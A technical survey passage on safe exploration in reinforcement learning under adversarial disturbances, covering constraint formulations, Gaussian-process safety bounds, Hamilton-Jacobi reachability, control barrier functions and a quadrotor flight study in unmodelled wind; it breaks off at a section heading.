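# Safe exploration under adversarial interference in deployed systems

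## Exploration, safety constraints and where an adversary can interfere

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits during the trials. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score better. Most work on the problem assumes that the environment is unknown but does not work against the system. A floor may be slippery, for example, but it does not become more slippery when that would do the most harm. Under adversarial interference, an adversary chooses the disturbances, false readings or altered scores, and the designer assumes that it picks whichever option does the most harm. The adversary can be a person, such as another driver, or a natural force such as wind, which the designer may treat as adversarial to prepare for the worst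 case rather than rely on a forecast. The problem is hardest in deployed systems, where trials happen on real hardware or with real users and nobody can undo a bad one.

A wheeled robot on a raised platform carries parcels to a point near an unfenced ledge. Its state is its position and speed, its actions are motor commands, and its policy is the rule that turns each state into an action. It earns a reward for every fast delivery. The shortest route runs along the ledge, but the robot has a poor model of how far it slides after braking. If it always takes the action that looks best given what it already knows, it may use the longer route forever. Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn what it does, such as braking slightly later than last time to see where the wheels stop. Exploration is safe when the robot stays within its stated limits while it is still learning.

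### Average cost and step-by-step limits

The usual mathematical form for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a threshold *d*. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where c_t is the cost at step *t* and E is the average over chance. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular, largely because cost then has the same structure as reward and the same algorithms can handle both. The weakness is the average. If a fall costs 1 and *d* is 0.01 per trip, a robot that drives off the platform once in a hundred trips meets the constraint.

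A state-wise constraint limits the cost of each step instead of the average cost. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm holding a glass. The arm may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and dropping the glass violates the constraint even after an hour of careful holding.

A cumulative constraint can guarantee a probability of safety, but it will reject some policies that are safe enough. *FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe policy optimisation, assigns 1 to each unsafe step and 0 to each safe one, and sets the threshold to zero. A threshold above zero still limits the probability of at least one unsafe step, because that probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If the expected number is at most 0.05 per trip, at least 95% of trips have no unsafe steps. But a low probability does not guarantee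 a low expected number. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of straying over a painted warning line, and stays there for 20 steps when it does. Its expected number is 0.2, four times the limit, although 99% of its trips have no unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same one-way implication with humanoid and aerial robots and concludes that the two formulations are not equivalent.

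### Safe during learning, or only afterwards

Many "safe" reinforcement learning methods guarantee safety only for the final policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) criticizes many CMDP algorithms for this, since they may violate the constraint at any point before they converge. In one common technique, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight times the cost, and raises the weight whenever the cost exceeds the threshold. The weight therefore grows in response to violations. These are harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot has to violate the constraint several times, perhaps by going over a ledge, before the penalty is large enough to stop it.

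Vignola and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the policy in use must satisfy the constraint in every episode, including the earliest. Their algorithm draws many candidate models of how the machine moves, clips them to fit the data so far, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays under a tightened threshold in every model. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both. They repeated the comparison on a remote-controlled race car running at 60 Hz, starting from recorded drives. The full check again stayed within the limit, while the average-only check led to higher costs. The limit applies to expected cost, so a single run can exceed it, and the theory assumes the noise is random, not chosen by an adversary.

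Safety against interference is a further property. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists training-time safety, deployment safety and robust safety as separate notions with separate methods. A system that keeps learning after deployment while under attack needs all three.

### Four points of interference, and the budget

A reinforcement learner interacts with its environment at a few points, and an adversary can interfere at each of them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) lists observations, actions, transition dynamics and rewards as elements that can each be uncertain. For safe exploration, it is more useful to treat actions as part of the dynamics and to add constraints as a separate element.

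Interference with the *dynamics* is a disturbance that changes how the state moves, as when somebody nudges the robot or oils the floor. Tampering with a motor command is also a disturbance. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) classifies attacks on both actions and states as alterations of the transition function, because both change where the machine goes.

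An adversary who interferes with the *observations* changes the sensor reading but not the true state. Suppose the robot stands 0.3 m from the ledge and its sensor reports 0.7 m. A policy that is safe when given true positions will follow its usual rule and drive the robot off the platform.

Interference with the *feedback* works more slowly. For example, an adversary might edit the log so that crossing the warning line appears to have carried no penalty. The edit does no harm until the learner updates its policy on the forged record. This kind of interference is called corruption, and it matters only to systems that keep learning.

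The constraints can also change. For example, somebody might repaint the warning line between rounds, after the robot has committed to a policy. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) studies this setting, where rewards and constraints may be drawn from a fixed probability distribution or chosen by an adversary.

A safety guarantee requires a limit on the adversary, called the budget. For a disturbance, the budget is usually the largest push per step; for a sensor attack, the largest error in a reading; and for corrupted feedback, often a total over the whole run, such as 50 forged rewards. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why attack strength is hard to choose when attacks are used for training. Perturbations compound along a trajectory, so an attack that is too strong makes the task unsolvable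 and leaves nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak produces no useful robustness. In a safety proof, the guarantee covers every adversary within the budget but does not extend to any outside it.

### Confidence bounds and regret

Much of the theory of safe exploration rests on the Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for an unknown function at every point. Let the function be the robot's sliding distance at each speed. Near speeds it has already tried, σ is small, and it grows with distance from them. To use this for safety the learner needs an interval that holds at all speeds at once and after every update. The lemma that Vignola and colleagues use supplies one: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value lies within βσ of the prediction, everywhere and after every episode. The multiplier is

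β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ))),

where *B* is an assumed bound on how far, and how roughly, the true function departs from the initial guess, γ is the most that the number of measurements so far could have revealed, and *m* is the number of state coordinates. If the model predicts a slide of 0.30 m with σ = 0.05 m and β = 3, the slide lies between 0.15 and 0.45 m. Braking half a metre from the ledge is then certified, and braking at 0.4 m is not. The lemma assumes normally distributed noise, and there is a trap in it for anyone facing an adversary. The formula for σ contains the places where the robot measured but not the values that it measured. With the model's settings held fixed, forged measurements drag the prediction away from the truth while the interval stays exactly as narrow as before.

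Two totals measure how well a learner does. Regret is the total reward lost over all rounds compared with the best permitted policy. If an adversary chooses the rewards and constraints, regret is measured against the best permitted strategy in hindsight. Cumulative violation is the total amount by which the learner broke the constraint. Theorists want both to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round tends to zero. For example, a violation that grows like the square root of the number of rounds comes to 100 units after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

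A running total of constraint violations can either give credit for safe rounds or count only the violations. If the robot overshoots its line by 10 cm on odd days and stops 10 cm short on even days, the signed total returns to zero every two days, while the total without credit grows by 10 cm. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) calls this error cancellation and points out that an algorithm with a signed total of zero can still keep violating the constraint in one episode and compensating in another. Regret can cancel in the same way. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) notes that a policy that breaks the constraint can earn more than the best permitted one, which makes its regret in that round negative. From here on, "cumulative violation" means the total without credit, unless a result only supports the weaker, signed total.

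### Why noise and an adversary need different margins

The simplest interference to plan for is random. In *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) study a machine whose next state is an unknown function of its present state and input, plus a normally distributed disturbance. They want the state to satisfy its limits at every step with a probability η that the designer picks in advance. The designer must supply a linear approximation of the machine, a bound on the error of that approximation, and the mean and spread of the disturbance. The inputs must also act directly on each quantity that has a limit.

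At every step, the method predicts the next state under the current policy and calculates the slack, which is the distance from the predicted state to the limit minus the worst approximation error. Then one of three things happens.

- If the slack can absorb the disturbance with the required probability, the robot explores. It takes the policy's action plus a random term, and the method caps the spread of that term so that √(exploration² + disturbance²) ≤ slack / z, where *z* is the number of standard deviations that the probability calls for.
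- If the robot is within its limits but the slack is too small, it applies a "stay" input, which contains no exploration and keeps the next state within the limits with the required probability.
- If a disturbance has already carried it outside, it applies a sequence of "back" inputs that return it within a set number of steps, with probability at least ξ.

Suppose the disturbance on the platform has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and there is a single limit, a perfect linear model and a 95% requirement, for which *z* is 1.645. When the predicted stopping point is 0.3 m short of the ledge, the total spread from the disturbance and exploration can be at most 0.18 m, which leaves 0.15 m for exploration. When it is 0.16 m short, the disturbance alone exceeds the allowed spread, so exploration stops. The robot therefore learns least about the strip beside the ledge, where the short route runs.

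Okawa and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum, whose speed had to stay within 6 radians per second in either direction, and on a two-jointed robot arm. They set η to 0.95 and ran 100 episodes of 100 steps, repeating this ten times. An earlier method from the same group, which ignored disturbances, also learned to reduce its costs, but only the new one kept the frequency of safe states at 95% or above at every step. By their formula, the margin in the pendulum test was between 2.2 and 2.4 standard deviations, wider than the 1.645 in the ledge example, because the method has to cover two limits at once and leave room for the steps spent returning to safe states. A 95% chance of safety at each step is a modest standard, since it allows an average of five unsafe steps in an episode of 100.

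If a steady push of 0.1 m towards the ledge replaces the random disturbance, the chance of going over rises from 5% to about 9.5%, given a predicted stopping point 0.3 m short of the ledge and an exploration spread of 0.15 m. No single push looks unusual, because none is larger than one standard deviation of the expected noise. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the average disturbance no longer holds. The fix is to subtract 0.1 m from the slack and reduce the exploration spread to 0.12 m.

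The gap becomes far larger over many steps. Suppose the robot coasts for 25 steps without correcting its position. If the pushes are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m each, many of them cancel. Their variances add to 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 square metres, so the total displacement has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and a one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 × 0.5, or about 0.82 m. An adversary that can push the robot 0.1 m each step can push in the same direction all 25 times and move it 2.5 m.

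The margin needed for noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the margin needed for an adversary grows in proportion to the number of steps, so at 100 steps they are about 1.6 m and 10 m. Over one or two steps, noise needs the larger margin, because the adversary's pushes have a maximum size and normally distributed pushes do not. The 0.82 m margin also covers only the robot's final position, whereas a state-wise constraint applies throughout the run. For symmetric random pushes like these, the chance of crossing at some point is at most twice the chance of being across at the end, so a margin of 0.98 m is enough to hold the risk over the whole run to 5%. That is still well under half the margin needed for the adversary.

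Coasting is the worst response. A robot that measures its true position and can retreat 0.1 m per step cancels each push, so it needs a margin of only one or two pushes. The region where this defence works indefinitely, whatever the adversary does within its budget, is called a robust invariant set, and much of the engineering work goes into computing one.

### What has to be known before the first trial

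If the robot starts with no knowledge, any motor command might send it over the ledge, including the command to stand still, so it has no safe first action. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that safe exploration is impossible in this case and adds assumptions that make it possible. The robot starts with a small set of safe states and known routes between them. Similar actions from similar states are also assumed to lead to similar results, with a known constant for how similar. If running the motor for 1.0 second took the robot to a certain spot, and each extra second moves it at most 0.4 m further, then running it for 1.1 seconds must take it to within 4 cm of that spot. If the robot can get back to its starting set from every point in that circle, the new action is safe to try. Each trial narrows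 the range of possible results for other untried actions, and the safe set grows. Setting the constant too high only slows this process, but setting it too low voids the guarantee. The paper also assumes a deterministic environment, with no noise and no adversary.

Other methods rely on different prior knowledge for the first step. Vignola and colleagues assume at least one policy that is safe under every model their initial knowledge allows. For the race car, that knowledge came from the recorded drives. Okawa and colleagues don't need a safe policy at the start, but they need the linear model, its error bounds and the distribution of the disturbance. Zhao and colleagues describe a general trade-off between how much the designer must know and how conservative exploration must be. If the designer already has a certified region, a safety controller can override any action that would leave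 it, but defining the region takes considerable knowledge of the environment. Growing the region from one safe policy takes less knowledge but makes exploration more conservative.

Safe exploration against an adversary also requires a bound on what the adversary can do. If a push can be of any size, no part of the platform is safe. This bound is the hardest requirement to establish by experiment. A robot can learn a good deal about an ordinary floor from a hundred gentle trials, but an adversary can push gently in all of them and save its full strength for the trial that brings the robot to the edge. The bound has to come instead from the physics of the motor, the rated strength of the wind, or a judgement about who could access the log files.

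## A quadrotor learning to fly in an unmodelled wind

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, learn to control its altitude above a hard floor. The learning algorithm could try anything inside a certified region, but a safety controller took over at the edge. Much of the later work on disturbances builds on this framework or reacts to its limits.

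The state has two parts, altitude and vertical speed. Vertical acceleration is the effect of thrust, minus gravity, plus a term *d* for all the forces the model leaves out. The team measured thrust by standing the vehicle on a scale and reading how much lighter it became at each motor setting. Altitude had to stay between the floor (0 m) and the ceiling (2.8 m) at every moment, which makes this a state-wise constraint. A motion-capture system supplied the true position, so the sensors were trustworthy, and a separate on-board controller kept the vehicle steady sideways, so the only thing to learn was how much thrust to apply.

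### The game between thrust and wind

A quadrotor falling at speed *v* that can decelerate at *a* under full thrust needs a height of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, that is 0.40 m. If wind can accelerate it downward by up to *d*, only a − d is left for braking, and the height becomes v²/(2(a − d)). For a *d* of 1.5 m/s², that is 0.57 m. A quadrotor half a metre up and falling at 2 m/s can therefore stop in still air but not in the worst wind. If *d* could reach 5 m/s², no height would be enough.

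The general method treats this as a game with two players. One chooses the thrust and the other chooses the disturbance, within its bound. Let l(x) be the distance from state *x* to the nearest limit, negative once the vehicle is past it. The score of a flight is the lowest value that *l* ever takes, so a single moment below the floor makes the score negative. The safety value is the score when both players play as well as they can:

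V(x) = inf_β sup_u inf_{t≥0} l(ξ(t)),

where ξ(t) is the state at time *t*, *u* is the thrust over the whole flight, and β is the disturbance's rule for answering it. At 1 m and falling at 2 m/s, V is 0.43 m under the 1.5 m/s² bound. At half a metre it is −0.07 m. The states with V ≥ 0 make up the largest robust invariant set within the limits.

The disturbance has an advantage because β can depend on the thrust chosen at the same instant, though not on future thrust. Real wind does not choose its direction or strength in response to the thrust, but Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, justify the assumption on the grounds that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever control the machine chose. A guarantee that holds against a disturbance with this advantage also holds if the worst gust occurs by chance.

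Most machines have no simple formula like the braking distance, so a computer calculates V on a grid of states. It starts with V equal to *l* everywhere and steps backwards in time. At each grid point it finds the thrust that raises V fastest against the disturbance that lowers it fastest, then updates V without letting it exceed *l*. When the values stop changing, they solve the game. Engineers call this Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, after the differential equation that the grid approximates. Fisac and colleagues stored the result as a table that the vehicle's software could read in constant time.

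The controller applies the learner's action when V(x) > 0 and otherwise applies the safe action, which is the thrust that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. The vehicle can't leave the region without crossing its edge, so overriding the learner there is enough to keep the vehicle inside, and the learner can take any action in the interior. Any thrust that keeps V from falling would also satisfy the theory, but Fisac and colleagues chose the strongest override because the extra height is useful if the model is wrong.

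If the bound is fixed in advance, this guarantee holds even against an adversary who can vary the disturbance in any way within that bound, provided the thrust model is correct.

### Setting the bound from flight data

A fixed bound on the disturbance has to be wide enough for the worst place in the room, and a wide bound leaves the learner less space to explore. Fisac and colleagues therefore also estimate the bound in flight. At each measurement, the software subtracts the model's predicted acceleration from the vehicle's actual acceleration and treats the difference as a noisy reading of the disturbance *d*. A Gaussian process fitted to these readings gives a mean and a standard deviation σ(x) for the disturbance at each state *x*. The new bound at *x* extends *z* standard deviations on either side of the mean.

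The parameter *p*, which sets *z*, is the probability that the true disturbance at a given state lies within the bound. The flights used *p* = 0.95, which gives *z* = 1.96. If the mean is zero and σ is 0.51 m/s², the bound is ±1.0 m/s² and the quadrotor in the braking example needs 0.50 m to stop. Raising *p* to 0.9999 widens the bound to about ±2.0 m/s² and increases the distance to 0.66 m. A *p* very close to 1 can leave no safe region. The confidence interval in the previous section held at all points at once, but *p* applies to one state at a time, so at *p* = 0.95 the bound may well be wrong at some states.

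The grid computation takes seconds or minutes, and in the meantime the vehicle flies on a bound that new measurements may contradict. So the software keeps a running confidence, λ(x), which is the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies within the bound, given every reading so far. For one component of disturbance,

λ(x) = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s),

where d₋ and d₊ are the ends of the bound in use, *m* and *s* are the updated mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Just after a new bound comes into use, λ equals *p* everywhere. Suppose readings near the floor then move the mean from 0 to 0.8 m/s² while the bound stays at ±1.0. With *s* still at 0.51, λ drops from 0.95 to 0.65.

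The second parameter, λ₀, is the confidence level at which the safety controller takes over. The learner now has control only if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀. In the example, a λ₀ of 0.9 triggers the override when the mean has drifted about a third of the way to the edge of the bound, and a λ₀ of 0.7 when it has drifted nearly three quarters of the way. A high λ₀ therefore interrupts the learner over small discrepancies, while a low one gives the disturbance more time to break the bound before the controller takes over. The two parameters interact because a low *p* gives the learner a larger region but makes later readings more likely to cast doubt on that region.

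With probability at least λ(x), the safe action keeps V from falling at that moment and place, but this doesn't guarantee that the rest of the flight is safe. If the bound is right at every state along one contour of V, the safe controller can keep the vehicle inside that contour forever, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues used this property to derive a stronger test, which overrides the learner when the probability that such a contour exists between the vehicle and the edge of the region becomes too low. But the test requires the joint probability that the bound holds at every point of a contour, and the numerical methods they had could handle only about 25 points. All the flights that checked the bound used λ.

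### Three flights

In the first experiment, the learner used a policy-gradient method to adjust the weights linking altitude and speed errors to thrust. Every weight started at zero, and the target altitude alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The safety controller used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s², and neither the re-estimation of the region nor the confidence check was running.

The learner's weights started at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the quadrotor dropped. At the edge of the region, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it a short distance above the floor. The quadrotor hovered there for some time, with control switching rapidly between the learner and the safety controller. At about 40 seconds the learner climbed towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, with overrides only during the steep descents, and the quadrotor had not hit the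 floor at any point in the flight.

The second experiment used every component. The weights started from hand-tuned values and the bound again started at ±1.5 m/s², but now the software could replace the bound. After 10 seconds of data it fitted a Gaussian process, spent about 2 seconds computing a new region, and switched to it at about 12 seconds. This region was too large because the few readings available had produced too tight a bound, and the measured disturbances soon approached its limits. λ fell below the threshold several times, and each time the safety controller made the vehicle climb instead of following its target towards the floor. A second fit, on the first 20 seconds of data, gave a region between the other two in size, and the safety controller no longer overrode the controls for lack of confidence. Although one region had been too large, the vehicle never left the region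 on which the estimates finally settled.

For the third, Fisac and colleagues switched to a lighter quadrotor that wind disturbs more easily, and widened the fixed bound to ±2 m/s². The learner, the safety controller and the confidence check were running, but the re-estimation was not. At about 45 seconds they turned on a fan on the ground, aimed across the flight path and tilted slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the vehicle descended. Holding position against the sideways air used some of the motors' capacity, and this appeared in the altitude model as an unpredicted force.

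With the check switched off, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it on, λ fell as the quadrotor descended into the moving air, the safety controller pulled it back up, and it stayed out of the affected zone for the rest of the flight. The comparison shows one trajectory with the check and one without, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives no failure rate. The override was also available in the flight that crashed, but it followed a table computed for a weaker disturbance, so it failed when the wind exceeded that budget.

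### A disturbance that waits

The fan is a poor stand-in for an adversary. It did not respond to the vehicle, and its effect grew gradually towards the floor, so the vehicle could detect it on the way down while there was still height to spare. The theory behind the estimated bound does not account for an adversary either. It assumes that *d* is a fixed, smooth function of the state, so that the force measured at half a metre today will be the same tomorrow. Fisac and colleagues suggest handling slow change by adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, which gives old readings less weight. This helps with a draining battery but does little against an opponent that chooses when to push.

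Suppose the adversary can push with 1.5 m/s² but holds back for the first 10 seconds. The software fits a Gaussian process to calm data and shrinks the bound to ±0.3 m/s². The braking distance from 2 m/s is now 0.43 m, so at that speed the learner may descend to 0.43 m above the floor before the override applies full thrust. If the adversary then pushes down at full strength, the vehicle needs 0.57 m to stop and hits the floor at about 1 m/s. The confidence check detects the change at once, but the vehicle is already at full thrust and cannot brake harder. The first flight's fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² would have covered this push, so the simplest of the three set-ups has the best guarantee here. Each refinement that gives the learner more room weakens that guarantee.

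Later work tracks fast changes by other means, usually with a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that is positive in the safe set and zero at its edge, together with a limit on how quickly *h* may fall. In the form that AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues use in *LBA-CBF* (2026), the simplest case requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(present state),

with α between 0 and 1. For the quadrotor, *h* could be the altitude minus the braking distance. If *h* is 0.20 m and α is 0.1, it must be at least 0.18 m one step later. A filter checks the learner's action against this condition and, if it fails, substitutes the nearest action that passes. This avoids solving a game on a grid, but somebody has to supply a suitable *h*, and the prediction of the next state is only as good as the model behind it.

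*Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024) improves that prediction with a neural network and a disturbance observer. The network learns lasting errors in the model, such as in how the tyres slip, and the observer estimates disturbances that change quickly. The observer predicts the state one sampling period ahead, compares the prediction with the measurement, and attributes the difference to an outside force. If a vehicle is 0.01 m/s slower than predicted after a hundredth of a second, the unexplained acceleration is 1 m/s². The estimate's error has a guaranteed bound only if there is a known limit on how fast the disturbance can change. With a limit of 10 m/s² per second and 100 updates a second, the estimate is never off by more than about 0.15 m/s², ignoring sensor noise.

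The budget now limits how fast the push can change, rather than its size. Ten calm seconds no longer bias the estimate, because the observer does not rely on them. The braking problem still remains. If the observer reports 0.3 m/s² now and correctly reports 1.5 m/s² a fraction of a second later, the filter has an accurate figure, but the motors cannot overcome that force in the height available. The filter can reserve enough height beforehand only if it has a bound on future pushes.

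Kalaria and colleagues tested the combination on a real one-tenth-scale car. It drove back and forth between two points in an arena 4.2 m square with a forbidden circle of radius 0.8 m in the middle. Because the battery limited training on the car, they first trained the policy in a simulator, without the circle, to reach the goals and avoid the walls. Each version then learned on the car for 10 minutes. Violations are the number of time steps per trip on which the car broke a constraint.

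| Version | Violations per trip | Average trip time, last 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier function | 146.1 | 5.42 s |
| Barrier with learned model errors | 7.33 | 3.42 s |
| Barrier with disturbance observer | 2.60 | 3.47 s |
| Barrier with both | 2.07 | 3.37 s |

The safest version was also the fastest, so safety did not reduce performance here. But its violation figure was still 2.07, and a state-wise constraint on a ledge or a floor allows no violations. The observer accounts for most of the improvement over the learned model alone. The hardware test had no imposed wind. The simulated benchmarks modelled wind as a force of constant size that kept rotating, and the combination of observer and learned model earned the highest rewards there.

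Another approach doesn't require the designer to know the disturbance's size or rate of change, as long as both are finite. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Enhanced Safeguard Control for High-Relative-Degree Systems*, add to the learner's action a push away from the boundary that grows without limit as the boundary gets closer. Their disturbances vary over time and include actuator faults, such as a motor with a constant bias, but must enter through the same channel as the controls. However strong the disturbance is, the push exceeds it close enough to the boundary, so the state never crosses.

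The quadrotor's motors provide at most 5 m/s² of braking, so they cannot overcome a disturbance of 6 m/s², however close the floor is. Wang and colleagues have in effect replaced the assumption of a known bound on the adversary with the assumption that the machine has unlimited strength. The proof also assumes continuous control, while a real controller holds each command until the next update. In their simulation of a robot with a speed limit of 15 m/s and 100 updates a second, the robot broke the limit between updates when the safeguard was weak. Raising the gain 500-fold made its acceleration oscillate, and raising it another tenfold kept the robot well below the limit but worsened its tracking. They give a rule that adjusts the gain during operation, and test the framework in two simulations but not on hardware.

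Two more recent projects used adaptive safety filters on real vehicles in moving air. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) comes closest to the fan test. It describes flights by a 38-gram quadrotor that had to stay at least 1 m from a fixed point while a tower fan blew on it. A neural network with no prior training learned the wind's effect from the last 10 seconds of data. The quadrotor lost its safety margin and recovered it during the flight, which is a weaker result than keeping it throughout.

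AL-Sunni and colleagues use a bank of up to 250,000 candidate models, each with its own wind, payload or friction. At every step the software scores each model by its prediction errors over a short window of recent steps. It keeps every model whose score is within a tolerance η of the best, and allows only actions that satisfy the barrier condition under all of them. Setting η to zero keeps only the best-fitting model, while a large enough η keeps the entire bank. In simulated flights with sudden wind reversals and an unknown load, the quadrotor stayed safe and reached its goal from every random starting point, while the adaptive and robust methods they compared it with succeeded in 0 to 88% of cases. They also report tests on a small real quadrotor, in wind and with a swinging load that suddenly dropped off, and on a model car on changing surfaces.

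Their guarantee requires that the models still in use include at least one that is no more optimistic about safety than the truth, and that some permitted action satisfies every condition. If the bank holds such a model, some tolerance η will keep it in use, but the controller has no way to determine that value, so they chose η by trial. A patient adversary exploits this just as it exploits the shrinking Gaussian process bound. If it stays quiet for longer than the window, the models with strong wind fit the data worst and may drop out. Keeping the whole bank in use prevents this, but brings back the cautious fixed bound that adaptation was meant to replace. In both of these projects it is the safety filter that adapts, whereas Fisac and colleagues had the flying policy itself learn in the air.

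### What overriding does to the learner

In the first flight, the overrides that saved the vehicle also slowed its learning. The policy-gradient method learns from the consequences of its own actions, but while the safety controller is flying, the consequences come from that controller's actions instead. Fisac and colleagues describe those observations as uninformative about the learner's policy. The learner had to wait for moments when rapid switching between the two controllers near the edge of the safe set pushed the vehicle back into the interior.

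One remedy is an algorithm that can learn from actions it did not choose. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) repeated the altitude task in simulation with such an algorithm, which followed the target decently after roughly 15 minutes of training under the safety controller. Kalaria and colleagues take a related approach, storing the corrected action instead of the learner's proposed one in the policy's training data.

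A learner can also adapt to the filter's overrides. If the filter blocks a steep bank, the aircraft banks less than commanded, and an adaptive controller may treat the shortfall as an error and increase its command. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) removes the filter's share of the discrepancy from the error signal so the learner does not compensate for it.

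How much a safety layer worsens tracking depends partly on when it is added. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a quadrotor flew a vertical loop under a 3 m ceiling. A policy given the safety layer only after training was 100% safe but tracked the loop 41 to 45% worse. Removing the layer from a policy that had trained with it reduced safety to 0%. This drop matters for deployment because a policy trained with a safety controller may have learned to rely on it, so a clean record with the controller is weak evidence of how the policy would fly alone.

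*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) avoids overrides by having the learner choose from a finite set of controllers, each certified in advance to keep a quadcopter within the safe set. This limits exploration, because the learner can find out which certified controller suits the conditions but can't discover uncertified manoeuvres.

### Keeping the region up to date

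The framework's other weakness is that its grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A quadrotor that moves only up and down has two, so a grid with 50 points per variable has 2,500 points. A model with ten variables, for position, speed, tilt and tilt rate, needs 50¹⁰ points, or about 10¹⁷. In the fan test, the software never recomputed the region, even with two variables.

Herbert and colleagues used three techniques to make recomputation faster. They split the ten-variable model into two parts with four variables each and one with two, which gives exact results if the parts do not depend on one another in certain ways. They also started each update from the previous V instead of from scratch, and solved the problem on a coarse grid before refining it. The last two techniques give a region that is either exact or too cautious. For the ten-variable model, an update took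 about three hours with splitting alone and about two minutes with all three techniques.

In their simulated version of the fan test, updating the two-variable region took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43. The time saved made little difference to the flight, because collecting data and refitting the Gaussian process took most of the time. However, it mattered a lot that the region was recomputed at all. When the wind started, the vehicle withdrew to a smaller region, as in 2017. The updated model then showed that the air was blowing upwards, which helps keep a quadrotor off the floor, so the vehicle could go back down. If it had only withdrawn, it would have stayed out of that part of the room unnecessarily.

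With ten variables, an update during a simulated flight took 3.3 minutes on average. An adversary that changes the wind every three minutes could keep the vehicle in its smaller region indefinitely, so that it stays safe but never regains the space to explore. The test also used a fixed controller that followed a figure of eight, so the region changed with the data but no policy was learning. Faster hardware will shorten the updates. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is meant to run on the robot itself. In its demonstration, the solver computed which fires each of six simulated quadcopters could reach within ten minutes as the wind changed.

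Splitting the model works in an empty, box-shaped room because the limits on each axis are separate, but a spherical obstacle makes the limits on each axis depend on the quadrotor's position along the others. For a ten-variable quadrotor flying among spheres, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) still describes computing V exactly on a grid as infeasible. It uses a learned approximation of V, which led to collisions in 0.004 to 0.16% of simulated runs.

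## Training against a simulated adversary before deployment

A simulated robot can fall off its platform thousands of times without damage. One strategy is therefore to do all the dangerous exploration in simulation, against an adversary that also learns, and to deploy only the finished policy. Neural networks replace the grid, so the method can handle machines with too many state variables for one. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is a clear early example of the strategy, and in 2026 several groups applied it to larger robots.

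### The states a robot can hold

Li and colleagues use the same safety value V(x) as in the quadrotor's game, and the robust invariant set is again every state with V(x) ≥ 0. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state *x*, negative if the state breaks the constraint. Because time now moves in discrete steps, V satisfies a recursion:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max_u min_a V(x′) }.

Here *u* is the control, *a* is the disturbance and *x′* is the next state. The adversary chooses *a* after seeing *u*. The worst moment is either the current one or a later one.

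Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 10 and a drop at cell 0. At each step it moves one cell either way or stands still, and then the wind may push it one cell towards the drop. The margin is the cell number minus 1. From cell 1 the robot can step to cell 2, and the worst gust pushes it back to cell 1. It can repeat this forever, so cells 1 to 10 all belong to the robust invariant set.

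The set would be the same without wind, but wind leaves the robot less room to explore. In still air, a trial step towards the drop from cell 2 ends in cell 1, but a gust would carry the robot over the edge. From cell 3, the worst result is cell 1. Trial steps towards the drop are therefore safe from cell 3 up when there is wind, rather than from cell 2 up.

If the wind can push two cells, the robot loses a cell per step even when it retreats. Starting from cell 7, it falls on the seventh step. A longer corridor only delays the fall. The robust invariant set is therefore empty, even though cells 1 to 10 all satisfy the constraint while the robot is in them.

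### Why the recursion needs a discount

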